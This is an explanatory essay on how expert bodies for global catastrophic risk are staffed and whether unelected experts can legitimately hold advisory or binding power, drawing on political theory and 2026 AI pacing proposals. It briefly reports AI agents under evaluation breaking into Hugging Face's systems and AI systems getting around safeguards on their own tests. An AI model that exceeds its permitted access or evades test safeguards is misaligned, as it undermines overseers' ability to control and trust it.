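# Choosing the Members of Expert Bodies for Global Catastrophic Risk, and Whether Unelected Experts Can Govern Legitimately

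## What these expert bodies are and why their membership is disputed

Expert bodies for global catastrophic risk are committees, panels and boards whose members assess global dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that people can no longer control. Governments, the United Nations and companies set them up. Their members are chosen for what they know and are not elected. Much of the dispute about these bodies concerns how the members are chosen and what right they have to speak for everyone, or to rule.

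In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its 40 members concluded that the end of this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. Few readers can check a conclusion like that, because it takes close knowledge of how companies train such agents, and some of the people who know most work for those companies. Yet a false alarm or false reassurance would affect everyone, including the billions of people who had no direct say in choosing the 40 members.

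### The basic terms

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. *Existential risks* are the subset that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Definitions of both terms vary. The U.S. Code, in a law of December 2022, defines global catastrophic risk by events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" and limits existential risk to human extinction. Scholars often define existential risk more broadly. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) also gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples. The choice of definition affects membership, because a body concerned only with extinction might manage with virologists, physicists and computer scientists, while one that also covers lasting dictatorship needs people who study states.

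*Technocracy* is government in which experts make decisions that others must follow, and hold that power because of their expertise. By this definition, a panel that only writes reports is not a technocracy, even if critics call it one. The word came into use in the 1920s. According to *Technocracy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry from the Frankfurt research centre Normative Orders, it first stood for the promise of rational and impartial government but is now normally a term of abuse or alarm. *Experts in Global Governance* (Christensen, 2021) contrasts the story that experts have quietly taken over with the opposite worry, that they are "useful idiots" whose standing politicians borrow as cover.

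*Legitimacy* has two senses that writers on the subject often confuse. A body has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to decide for others, whether or not they believe it does. It has *perceived legitimacy* if people accept that it has this right, which surveys can measure. A fair and competent panel might have normative legitimacy even if nobody trusts it, while a panel of fake experts might gain only perceived legitimacy through good publicity.

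*Accountability* is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, split the common definition into three parts: the actor provides information, the information is discussed, and misconduct can lead to sanctions. A committee that only publishes its minutes meets just the first requirement.

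### Four levels of power

Members' powers vary widely. The weakest is to *assess evidence*, which means setting out what researchers know and how sure they are, then leaving governments to decide what to do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a precedent for a possible commission on the most advanced AI.

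A body may also be able to *raise a formal alert*, a warning with legal standing. Under the European Union's AI Act, an alert from a scientific panel can lead the European Commission to investigate a particular AI model.

Other bodies *recommend action*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The body had no power to create either one, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

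The greatest power is to *permit or forbid an activity*, and for a detailed example one has to look to a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A technical body would administer these limits. If delay posed a security risk, its Director-General could change them alone and immediately, for thirty days. The change would then lapse unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and either could veto the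 change.

Assessing, alerting and recommending are forms of *advisory power*; permitting, forbidding and ordering are *binding power*. Most existing global bodies only assess or advise. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, reports an offender to the UN Security Council and cannot itself force the state to comply. (Formal power and influence can come apart, of course. Advice that every government follows does more than an order that none of them enforces.)

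Several proposals would let experts make binding decisions. Ho and colleagues consider international AI institutions that could issue licences and control inputs such as computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes compulsory audits, under international oversight, of AI development above a set amount of computing. Governments have begun to use similar language. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. One reason they gave, in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), was that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards on their own tests. The leaders have not created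 such a body, and their call for oversight leaves open whether scientists or governments would have the final say.

### Who picks the picker

Suppose a health minister has to fill a panel on engineered pandemics. The minister is not a virologist and cannot tell which virologists are able and which are merely confident, so the minister asks an adviser. But choosing the adviser took the same skill, and so did choosing whoever vouched for the adviser. Anyone who picks experts faces this chain of choices, which philosophers call a regress.

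In many trades, laypeople can judge experts by their results. People who know no engineering can see which bridges stand. Global catastrophes leave almost no such record, because nobody has yet managed the aftermath of a nuclear war or regained control of a runaway AI system. Experts who warn and experts who reassure may look equally good until a catastrophe happens. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a warning from the members of the UN's AI panel in their first report that governments need scientific evidence to act well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has gone. Experts therefore have to be appointed before events can show whether they were good choices.

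The minister could instead ask the field to rate its own members, but few people study catastrophic risk as a subject in itself. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document that mentions global catastrophic or existential risk, and found 3,437. The yearly output had grown from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Most of the research came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small group of authors had written many of the articles. The search missed the far larger literature on pandemics or climate that never uses these terms, so a body on one hazard has more people to draw on than these figures suggest, though a body that must compare hazards may not. The study also relied on people in the field to decide what belonged to it. Its nine authors, who all had experience or publications in the subject, dropped any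 cluster of papers that most of them thought irrelevant.

Legislators have tended to avoid the difficulty. The American law of 2022 requires a report to Congress every ten years, and the U.S. Code lists "expert estimates" first among the report's contents. The law defines eleven terms, including critical infrastructure and tribal government, but not "expert". It names the officials who must take part in the assessment and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency add any other stakeholders they think appropriate.

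The chain of people choosing who will choose the experts always ends with an act of authority: a treaty, a vote or a signature. The person or institution that makes the final choice of members is the *appointing authority*. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the American and Chinese governments appoint the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall the holder. Arrangements of this kind can at most ensure that whoever makes the final choice has a right to make it, not that they can recognise competence. An argument over who knows enough therefore quickly becomes an argument over legitimacy.

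### Three places where legitimacy can come from

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in his 1999 work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt later added a third. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) explains all three using Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by, of and for the people. *Input legitimacy* is government by and of the people, and comes from participation, as citizens voice demands, choose representatives and get a response. *Output legitimacy* is government for the people, and comes from rules that solve the problem. Schmidt's addition, *throughput legitimacy*, comes from how the process runs between input and output. She describes it as government *with* the people, adding a preposition to Lincoln's formula.

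For a panel on catastrophic risk, input legitimacy depends on which governments or publics had a say in the appointments. Throughput legitimacy depends on practices such as open criteria, declared interests and published reasons. Output legitimacy depends on whether the panel's warnings were right and whether they made anyone safer.

Scharpf thought that good results could make up for limited participation, and vice versa. He also thought that the European Union had to rely on results, since Europeans lacked the common identity that gives participation its force. People worldwide share even less of a common identity, and there is no world electorate, so by the same reasoning a global body has to rely on results even more. But outsiders cannot see those results. If a panel urges a halt to some line of research and no pandemic follows, nobody can tell whether the advice saved millions of lives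 or only prevented the development of a vaccine.

Because citizens' participation is remote and results cannot be assessed, legitimacy depends mostly on process. Schmidt and Wood consider process indispensable under these conditions, but insufficient on its own. A bad procedure can discredit both participation and results, but a good one does not compensate for bad results or absent citizens. Schmidt and Wood name accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness as qualities of a good process, but these can conflict. More formal accountability may go with a narrower circle of participants, and a process open to everyone may fill up with business lobbyists. On their account, perfecting the appointment rules would not settle the question of legitimacy, though founders may be tempted to think it does because they can control procedure far more easily than participation or results.

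The UN's AI panel is already under strain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance. He says governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible.

### Two centuries of the same idea

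The belief that international problems are technical, and so should be left to specialists, is much older than AI. In *International Organization as Technocratic Utopia* (2021), Jens Steffek calls this belief technocratic internationalism and identifies four phases in its history. Its supporters think scientists, bureaucrats and lawyers should manage international relations instead of politicians and diplomats.

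A pioneering phase ran from the Congress of Vienna to the First World War. The French theorist Henri de Saint-Simon imagined a world council led by scientists and technicians, and some of his followers later helped found the international unions that ran telegraphs (from 1865) and post (from 1874), according to E-IR's *The Technocratic Legacies of International Organisations*. These unions had membership rules, voting procedures and permanent secretariats, and they gave small states a way into international affairs that they had mostly lacked through diplomacy.

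Between the wars the idea became utopian. Raymond Fosdick, an American lawyer who became a League of Nations official, expected in 1919 that the League's duties would be "more non-political than political". From 1920 to 1950 British and American campaigners wanted states to hand control of aviation, and later atomic energy, to international agencies. Their campaign is the closest parallel in this history to the current proposals for binding power over AI.

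From the 1940s to the 1960s, technocracy was the usual way to build an international institution. Its best-known theorist, David Mitrany, wanted a separate agency for each problem, covering the problem's full extent regardless of national borders. Ernst Haas, who revised the theory, preferred governance *with* experts to governance *by* experts. His distinction is close to the one between advisory and binding power.

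In *Learning to love the technocrats again* (2021), Steffek describes how opinion turned against international organisations after the 1970s. The right complained of rigid and wasteful bureaucracy, and the left of lost democratic control. By the end of the century, international organisations faced mass street protests for the first time. Steffek thinks climate change and pandemics leave humanity little choice but to empower such organisations again.

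In another paper, *International organization, technocracy and the populist backlash*, Steffek writes that their defenders typically appeal to technical competence, efficient problem-solving and the impartial defence of the public interest. The claims to competence and impartiality hold only if the right people are chosen. The historical record on impartiality is poor. The E-IR survey shows how nineteenth-century talk of neutral science served to justify empire, with European engineers and officials presenting their own plans for other continents as technical necessity. That history gives governments in Africa and Asia good reason to ask who sits on a global panel.

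### The order of decisions

Early choices are hard to undo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) makes this case about a possible American regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. It argues that whether the regulator works will depend on design decisions that people are making now.

The founder of an expert body first decides how much power it will have, because a body that can forbid things needs a far better claim to legitimacy than one that writes reports. The founder then settles who appoints the members, which is where the regress of who chooses the choosers stops. The appointing authority needs *selection criteria*, the written or unwritten tests for who is eligible and who is preferred. These usually admit more people than there are seats, so someone has to balance the list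 by region, discipline and outlook. *Conflicts of interest*, the financial, professional or personal ties that could bias a member's judgement or reasonably appear to, can be examined only once candidates are named. The founder must then decide how long members serve, who can remove them and who they answer to. The public's role is usually settled last, but a founder who wants citizens to help choose the members or set the limits of the body's power has to involve them from the start.

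## Deciding how much power unelected experts should hold

Binding power needs a stronger justification than advisory power because its mistakes are harder to escape. A government can ignore a bad report, but those subject to a licensing board must follow its decisions, and the board's errors either stop harmless projects or let dangerous ones go ahead with official approval. Political theorists developed most of the arguments about such power with central banks, food regulators and nuclear weapons in mind, and they only partly apply to newer hazards.

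### Reasons to hand decisions to experts

According to Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, the usual defence of unelected bodies combines two ideas. The first is that specialists know things that politicians and voters do not, so they can make better-informed decisions. The second is that politicians can make promises people believe if they give up the power to change the policy later. In 2002 the European Commission praised its agencies for "purely technical evaluations of very high quality", free from political influence.

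The argument for giving experts power because of their knowledge is easy to see when a laboratory wants to alter a flu virus. Virologists should judge whether a particular mutation would let the virus spread between mammals, because a referendum would get the answer right only by chance.

Speed is another reason to give power to a standing agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes political institutions as very slow. AI models took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A standing agency can change a rule in days, while a legislature may need years. But acting quickly requires somebody on duty with authority to act, and that person need not be an expert. Largely for the sake of speed, the United States lets its president, an elected politician, order a nuclear launch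 alone.

The argument about promises comes largely from monetary policy, where economists built on work that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977. If a government promises low inflation and firms and unions believe it, they hold down prices and wages. The government can then cut interest rates before an election to create a short boom. Firms and unions expect this, so they disbelieve the promise and raise prices and wages in advance. The country ends up with higher inflation and no boom. Central bankers who don't face election have less reason to break the promise, so people can believe them.

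The evidence that independent central banks reduce inflation is decent but disputed. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no visible loss of growth. Adam Posen replied that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. If so, independence explains less of the difference in inflation.

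Governments face much the same temptation with catastrophic risk. A government might promise to stop any AI model that fails a safety test. Suppose a model then fails six months before an election, when its developer has already spent billions of dollars and a foreign rival is close behind. The government would have strong reasons to waive the rule, and developers who expect a waiver will spend less on passing the test.

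Long time horizons make this worse, because the people with most to lose from a catastrophe may be too young to vote or not yet born. An agency outside electoral politics is freer to consider their interests, but independence doesn't give its staff a motive to do so.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the most far-reaching case for concentrated power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from household materials. The hypothesis is that continued invention will make devastation extremely likely at some point unless humanity leaves its present condition. In that condition,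 the police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people want many different things. Bostrom's remedies are much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes what such policing could involve. Everyone might wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watching the feeds could send drones or police. Bostrom presents this as what a vulnerable world might require, and warns that a tyrant could use the system. Cremer and Kemp do not accept that it is only a thought experiment, because Bostrom's article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications and he promoted the idea in a TED talk.

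Bostrom's argument is about the capacity to act, and he doesn't call for government by scientists. But someone with technical knowledge would have to recognise a black ball before anyone used it, perhaps from theory alone. The people who made this judgement would hold more power than any central banker has had.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worried that central bankers had become too powerful for a democracy. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when a legislature may insulate an agency from day-to-day politics. The legislature must be able to state the agency's goal, and the public's wishes about that goal must be fairly settled. Politicians must have real trouble sticking to the goal on their own. The agency's tools must be likely to work, outside experts must be able to judge its performance, and legislators must be able to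 see whether the arrangement is succeeding. The agency must not make big choices about society's values or about who wins and who loses.

British monetary policy comes reasonably close. The Chancellor sets the Bank of England a 2% inflation target, and statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the public could see that the Bank had missed its target.

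Catastrophic risk meets the condition about broken promises, for the reasons above, but has more trouble meeting the one about the goal. "Prevent a catastrophe" would justify almost any degree of strictness, so a legislature would have to add a number. American nuclear regulation shows that a numerical goal is possible. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby face from other accidents. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets this goal because they know its parts and how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape human control.

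Legislators could choose a goal that is easier to measure, such as the cap on computing in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods become more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model below the cap.

Results are also hard to observe. If a careful regulator keeps the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 1%, the probability of a decade without catastrophe is about 99% under the careful regulator and about 90% under the careless one. A country can therefore learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about which regulator it has, even though the annual risk is ten times as high under the careless one. Near misses are somewhat more informative. People learned more about loss of control from the breach of Hugging Face in 2026 than they would have from a quiet year, but experts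 may disagree about how close it came to catastrophe.

Tucker's test rules out complete delegation because the value choices are so large. Stopping an AI project may delay medicines it would have helped discover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But letting the project continue exposes people around the world to a danger they never accepted. Knowing how neural networks learn doesn't help anyone weigh that danger against the delay in finding new medicines.

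Parts of the job do pass the test. An agency could check whether a company's security meets a published standard, or measure how much computation went into a model, without deciding how much risk is worth taking. Tucker also wants legislators to decide in advance what happens when an emergency pushes an agency to the limits of its powers. This matters more here than in banking because an agency for catastrophic risk would make its most important decisions in emergencies.

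### Why knowing better may not be enough

In the kind of delegation Tucker describes, a democracy gives experts power for its own benefit and can take it back. Some people make the bolder claim that experts should rule because they know best. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this *guardianship* and traced it to Plato. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl grants that people often sensibly defer to experts. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut. But the patient chose the surgeon and can refuse the operation, whereas people under guardianship give up the final say.

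Dahl then argues that technical knowledge wouldn't be enough for guardians, since rulers must also decide which ends are worth pursuing and what to sacrifice for them, and no science settles that. Even the technical side of a large decision involves trade-offs and guesses under uncertainty, which a specialist in one part of the problem may judge no better than anyone else. Guardians would also need the virtue to use their power for others, and citizens would need a reliable way to find such people and keep them virtuous. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl applied this argument to a subject that seemed well suited to rule by guardians. A physicist may know what a warhead would do to a city without having any special insight into whether a government should threaten to use it.

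David Estlund's objection to rule by experts holds even if the experts know better. *Democratic Authority* (2008) separates the claims that political questions can have correct answers, that some people know those answers better than others, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to accept the first two, but the third does not follow from them. Someone can be right, as a dietitian might be about what a neighbour should eat, and still have no right to give orders.

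Estlund argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. The promise of better decisions does not meet this test, because reasonable people can always doubt a proposed list of experts. The experts may share biases that come with their education, class, sex or nationality, and these may do more harm than their knowledge does good. Organisers can correct for the biases they know about, but others may go unnoticed. Estlund was arguing against schemes to give educated people extra votes, but the argument also applies well to the young field of global catastrophic risk, where Jehn and colleagues found that most research comes from two countries.

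The objection doesn't show that voters are less biased than experts, and in Estlund's own theory, democracy is valuable partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance. It also doesn't rule out an agency that an elected legislature created and can abolish. Its officials get their authority from the law, and their knowledge is only the reason the legislature hired them.

### What a stopping threshold contains

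The problem of *inductive risk* makes it hard for an expert agency to supply only the facts and leave the choice of values to politicians, as its defenders might propose. Evidence never proves a claim completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects a claim risks being wrong. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one, which is partly a matter of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, and Carl Hempel later named it.

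Fjørtoft compares two tests. Analysts at a technology company testing whether a red button attracts more clicks than a blue one can accept fairly weak evidence, because little depends on the answer. Scientists judging whether a food additive is safe will want much stronger evidence. Statisticians often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, but no observation shows that the figure should be 5% rather than 1%. A lower figure means fewer false alarms but more missed effects.

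The same thing happens when an agency decides which AI training runs to stop. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 proposed runs would end in disaster. The agency has a test that gives each run a danger score, and it must choose the score at which it will stop a run.

| | Dangerous runs stopped | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Low threshold | 9 | 1 | 99 |

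With the low threshold, the agency prevents three more disasters but also stops 90 more harmless projects. This is worthwhile only if one disaster is worse than 30 needless stops, which nobody can determine from the test results.

Let *k* be the number of needless stops that together would be as bad as one disaster. If a run has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected harm, measured in needless stops, is *p* × *k* from allowing it and 1 − *p* from stopping it. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 9, the agency should stop any run that has more than a 10% chance of disaster. The threshold falls to about 3.2% with *k* at 30 and to 0.1% with *k* at 999. An official who announces a threshold of 0.1% is therefore treating one disaster as being as bad as 999 needless stops, even without saying so.

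In this field, an expert's values can outweigh every other consideration. Cremer and Kemp discuss a calculation of Bostrom's that assumes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future. On that assumption, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than billions of present lives. An expert who reasons this way sets *k* so high that almost any suspicion would justify a stop. But Bostrom's outlook also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent stop would be an astronomical loss. Two experts might therefore agree on every measurement and on the immense value of the future, and still give opposite orders.

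The classic reply, which Fjørtoft traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that experts should report only the probability, and a minister or a parliament should choose *k*. This is good practice where it works. Fjørtoft objects that experts are often unsure about their own uncertainty, and that judgements of this kind come up throughout the research. For example, if an AI model fails to complete a dangerous task because the testers' software crashed, the testers must decide whether to count the failure as reassuring. The probability that the parliament receives will already depend on many such decisions.

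Fjørtoft concludes that an unelected institution needs more *democratic value input* as its inductive risk rises. Inductive risk combines the chance of error with the harm an error would do, which grows with the institution's power. A specialised agency that relies on well-established science may only need to be open about its value judgements. Fjørtoft thinks central banks probably belong in the middle of the scale, though people often put them at the bottom. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, is at the top because its migration forecasts are very uncertain and its mistakes directly affect vulnerable people.

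A body that can permit or forbid potentially catastrophic work would have more power and face more uncertainty than most expert bodies. A panel that only assesses such work also faces great uncertainty, but its errors do less damage because it has less power.

Public values should affect how much evidence experts require, but not how they interpret it. Fjørtoft anticipates the objection that a plebiscite on nuclear policy would be disastrous, and agrees. To learn the public's values, an agency might consult surveys or deliberative forums and filter out views based on prejudice or factual error, though someone would have to decide which views to exclude. Fjørtoft also leaves open how much inductive risk is acceptable, so the theory is more useful for ranking institutions than for helping a founder decide how much power to give experts.

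### Citizens as a check on experts

Cremer and Kemp want a much larger role for the public. *Democratising Risk*, which they wrote while working at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, mainly criticises their own field. They argue that the field's most influential publications rest on unusual values, including the beliefs that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value and that people today have an overriding duty to bring it about. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which this outlook belongs. They think it reckless to rely on one minority view when so much is uncertain, though they do not say that its values are false.

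Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse group of scholars to go on studying the risks and recommending policies, though critics sometimes misread the paper as a plan to replace experts with citizens. Deliberative assemblies would then discuss the recommendations, and a wider pool of ordinary citizens would have to approve them, since it is they who will bear the risk.

They give several reasons. The future of humanity is a shared project, so excluding some views from it requires a strong argument. Diverse groups make better decisions. Democracies also refuse extreme measures that a small group might persuade itself to take. They warn that governments often use emergencies to gather power and conceal it. They cite a study of natural disasters in which countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers suffered more deaths, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They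 think the threat of nuclear war made the United States more secretive and less democratic without clearly making it safer.

The claim about diverse groups is the weakest of these. It draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial and can't support conclusions about real societies. Large groups can also magnify mistakes. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance, perhaps because the truth is counterintuitive.

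Public caution can also cause harm. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors with broad public support. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power.

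On the other side, Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. The evidence is impressive, but it comes from countries whose elected governments already delegate a great deal to experts. It supports electing governments more than it supports sending each expert proposal to an assembly.

Central banks are a counterexample to any rule that citizens must approve what experts decide. No assembly votes on interest rates, and few people want one to. Cremer and Kemp could accept this, because they write about policies, not every decision made under them. Citizens might approve the rule that an AI model must stop at a certain level of danger and leave the measurements to specialists. This would be quite similar to Tucker's arrangement, with a deliberative assembly added to the legislature, though Cremer and Kemp don't explain how it would work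 in an emergency.

### Standards for a body with no electorate

Tucker relies on a national legislature to state the goal and watch the agency, but there is no world legislature to do this for a global body. In his 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, Dahl doubted that international organisations could ever be under democratic control. He argued that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in well-run democracies, and would have still less over a body that served billions of people, because each person's influence shrinks as the community grows. He thought such organisations may still be worth having, but that their founders should admit this loss of control and count it as a disadvantage.

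*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a standard of legitimacy that a global institution could meet. It first requires the ongoing consent of democratic states, because a dictator's consent is not evidence of what his subjects want. But consent alone is not enough, since powerful states can pressure weaker ones into signing and citizens have little influence over what their governments sign.

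Buchanan and Keohane therefore add three tests of an institution's conduct. First, it must not seriviolate basic human rights, a test that Bostrom's surveillance system would struggle to pass. Second, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide, which is an easier standard than matching an ideal institution. Third, it must have integrity, meaning that it follows the procedures and pursues the goals it professes. An agency that promised to treat all countries alike but inspected only the weak ones would fail the third test, even if it prevented many disasters.

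The last requirement is that the institution give outsiders the reliable information they need to apply these tests. It must explain itself in terms they can follow, and let outside scientists, journalists and campaigners challenge its conduct and even its goals. This is especially difficult for expert bodies on catastrophic risk. A panel that assesses engineered viruses can't publish its most important findings if they would help someone build one. It could show them to independent reviewers with security clearance, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

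For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of their criteria, but not every criterion is strictly necessary. Their standard can therefore be applied to a body whose benefits nobody can yet observe, although such a body has to do better on the other criteria to compensate.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, think that discussions of AI governance pay too little attention to procedure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they criticise the habit of calling governance good because it leads to good outcomes. They think legitimate authority also needs at least a minimum of democracy, so the people subject to it must have a say in authorising it. An expert agency can exercise power that a democratic process has delegated to it, but it can't give itself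 that power. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short.

Buchanan and Keohane accept the consent of democratic states as a substitute for a world electorate, while Erman and Furendal require more than that, and Dahl doubted that anyone could provide it. This disagreement matters little for a panel that publishes assessments, since readers can reject its conclusions, but it matters a great deal for a body that gives orders. If Dahl was right, a global agency with binding power would have to base its legitimacy on the consent of states and on its own conduct, and its supporters should say so.

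### Who would stop an AI training run

These standards now apply to real proposals. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to pace the most advanced development as a whole. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

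The analyst Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that government agencies or third parties licensed by the government would test the models, and that the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. A "qualified agency" would run a system of capability thresholds, under which sufficiently powerful models would need matching safeguards. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train. Whether the agency was qualified would depend on its staff and on who chose them.

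There are several rival schemes. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Trump administration already had a framework that amounted to licensing in practice. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration had not published this framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

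| Proposal or system | Who could stop a training run | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A government agency | A "qualified agency" that runs capability thresholds |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new federal department, by refusing a permit | The secretary's office, which can adjust it over time |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A technical body under a council of states | The treaty; the Director-General can change it for 30 days |
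| OpenAI's essay | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| US administration's framework | Not public in October 2026 | Not public in October 2026 |

The right-hand column matters most for legitimacy. Whoever sets the limit chooses *k*, the number of needless stops considered as bad as one disaster. Tucker's conditions would require Congress to make that choice, or at least state it clearly enough for an agency to apply. The Ban Superintelligence Act instead lets the secretary's office define "advanced". This has one advantage over an independent board, since a president who answers to voters can dismiss the secretary. Dahl would have counted that in the Act's favour, but someone who worries about broken promises would see it as the weakness that independence is meant to fix.

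Congress can't state a goal that nobody has defined. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean or how to carry it out, and predicts that politicians will adopt a flawed version if better ones aren't ready. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had defined pacing in August as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction. That definition is clear enough for a debate, but a law would have to specify the level. The group had spent less than a week on its proposals and called them tentative.

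Companies can't reliably regulate themselves. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that the wait might grow and that Anthropic had also delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. This is a milder form of the problem of broken promises, because a company that believes in a longer wait still has reasons to choose a shorter one when its rivals don't have to wait at all.

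Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, concludes that the industry can't restrain itself. In the September essay, Amodei had compared outside monitors inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. The comparison is still useful, and better than the usual analogy with interest rates. A bank supervisor checks each firm against published rules, such as how much capital it must hold, and can make it stop what it is doing. An agency for AI could work the same way once legislators had written the rules.

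Experts disagree about AI risk, so legislators cannot simply follow expert opinion. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement, and that the best course is to pause research and development as soon as possible. Amodei and Lifland could each choose a board of able, honest people, and the two boards would probably stop different projects. Estlund's worry about hidden bias therefore has a practical counterpart, which is that the choice of members may settle the policy before the board first meets.

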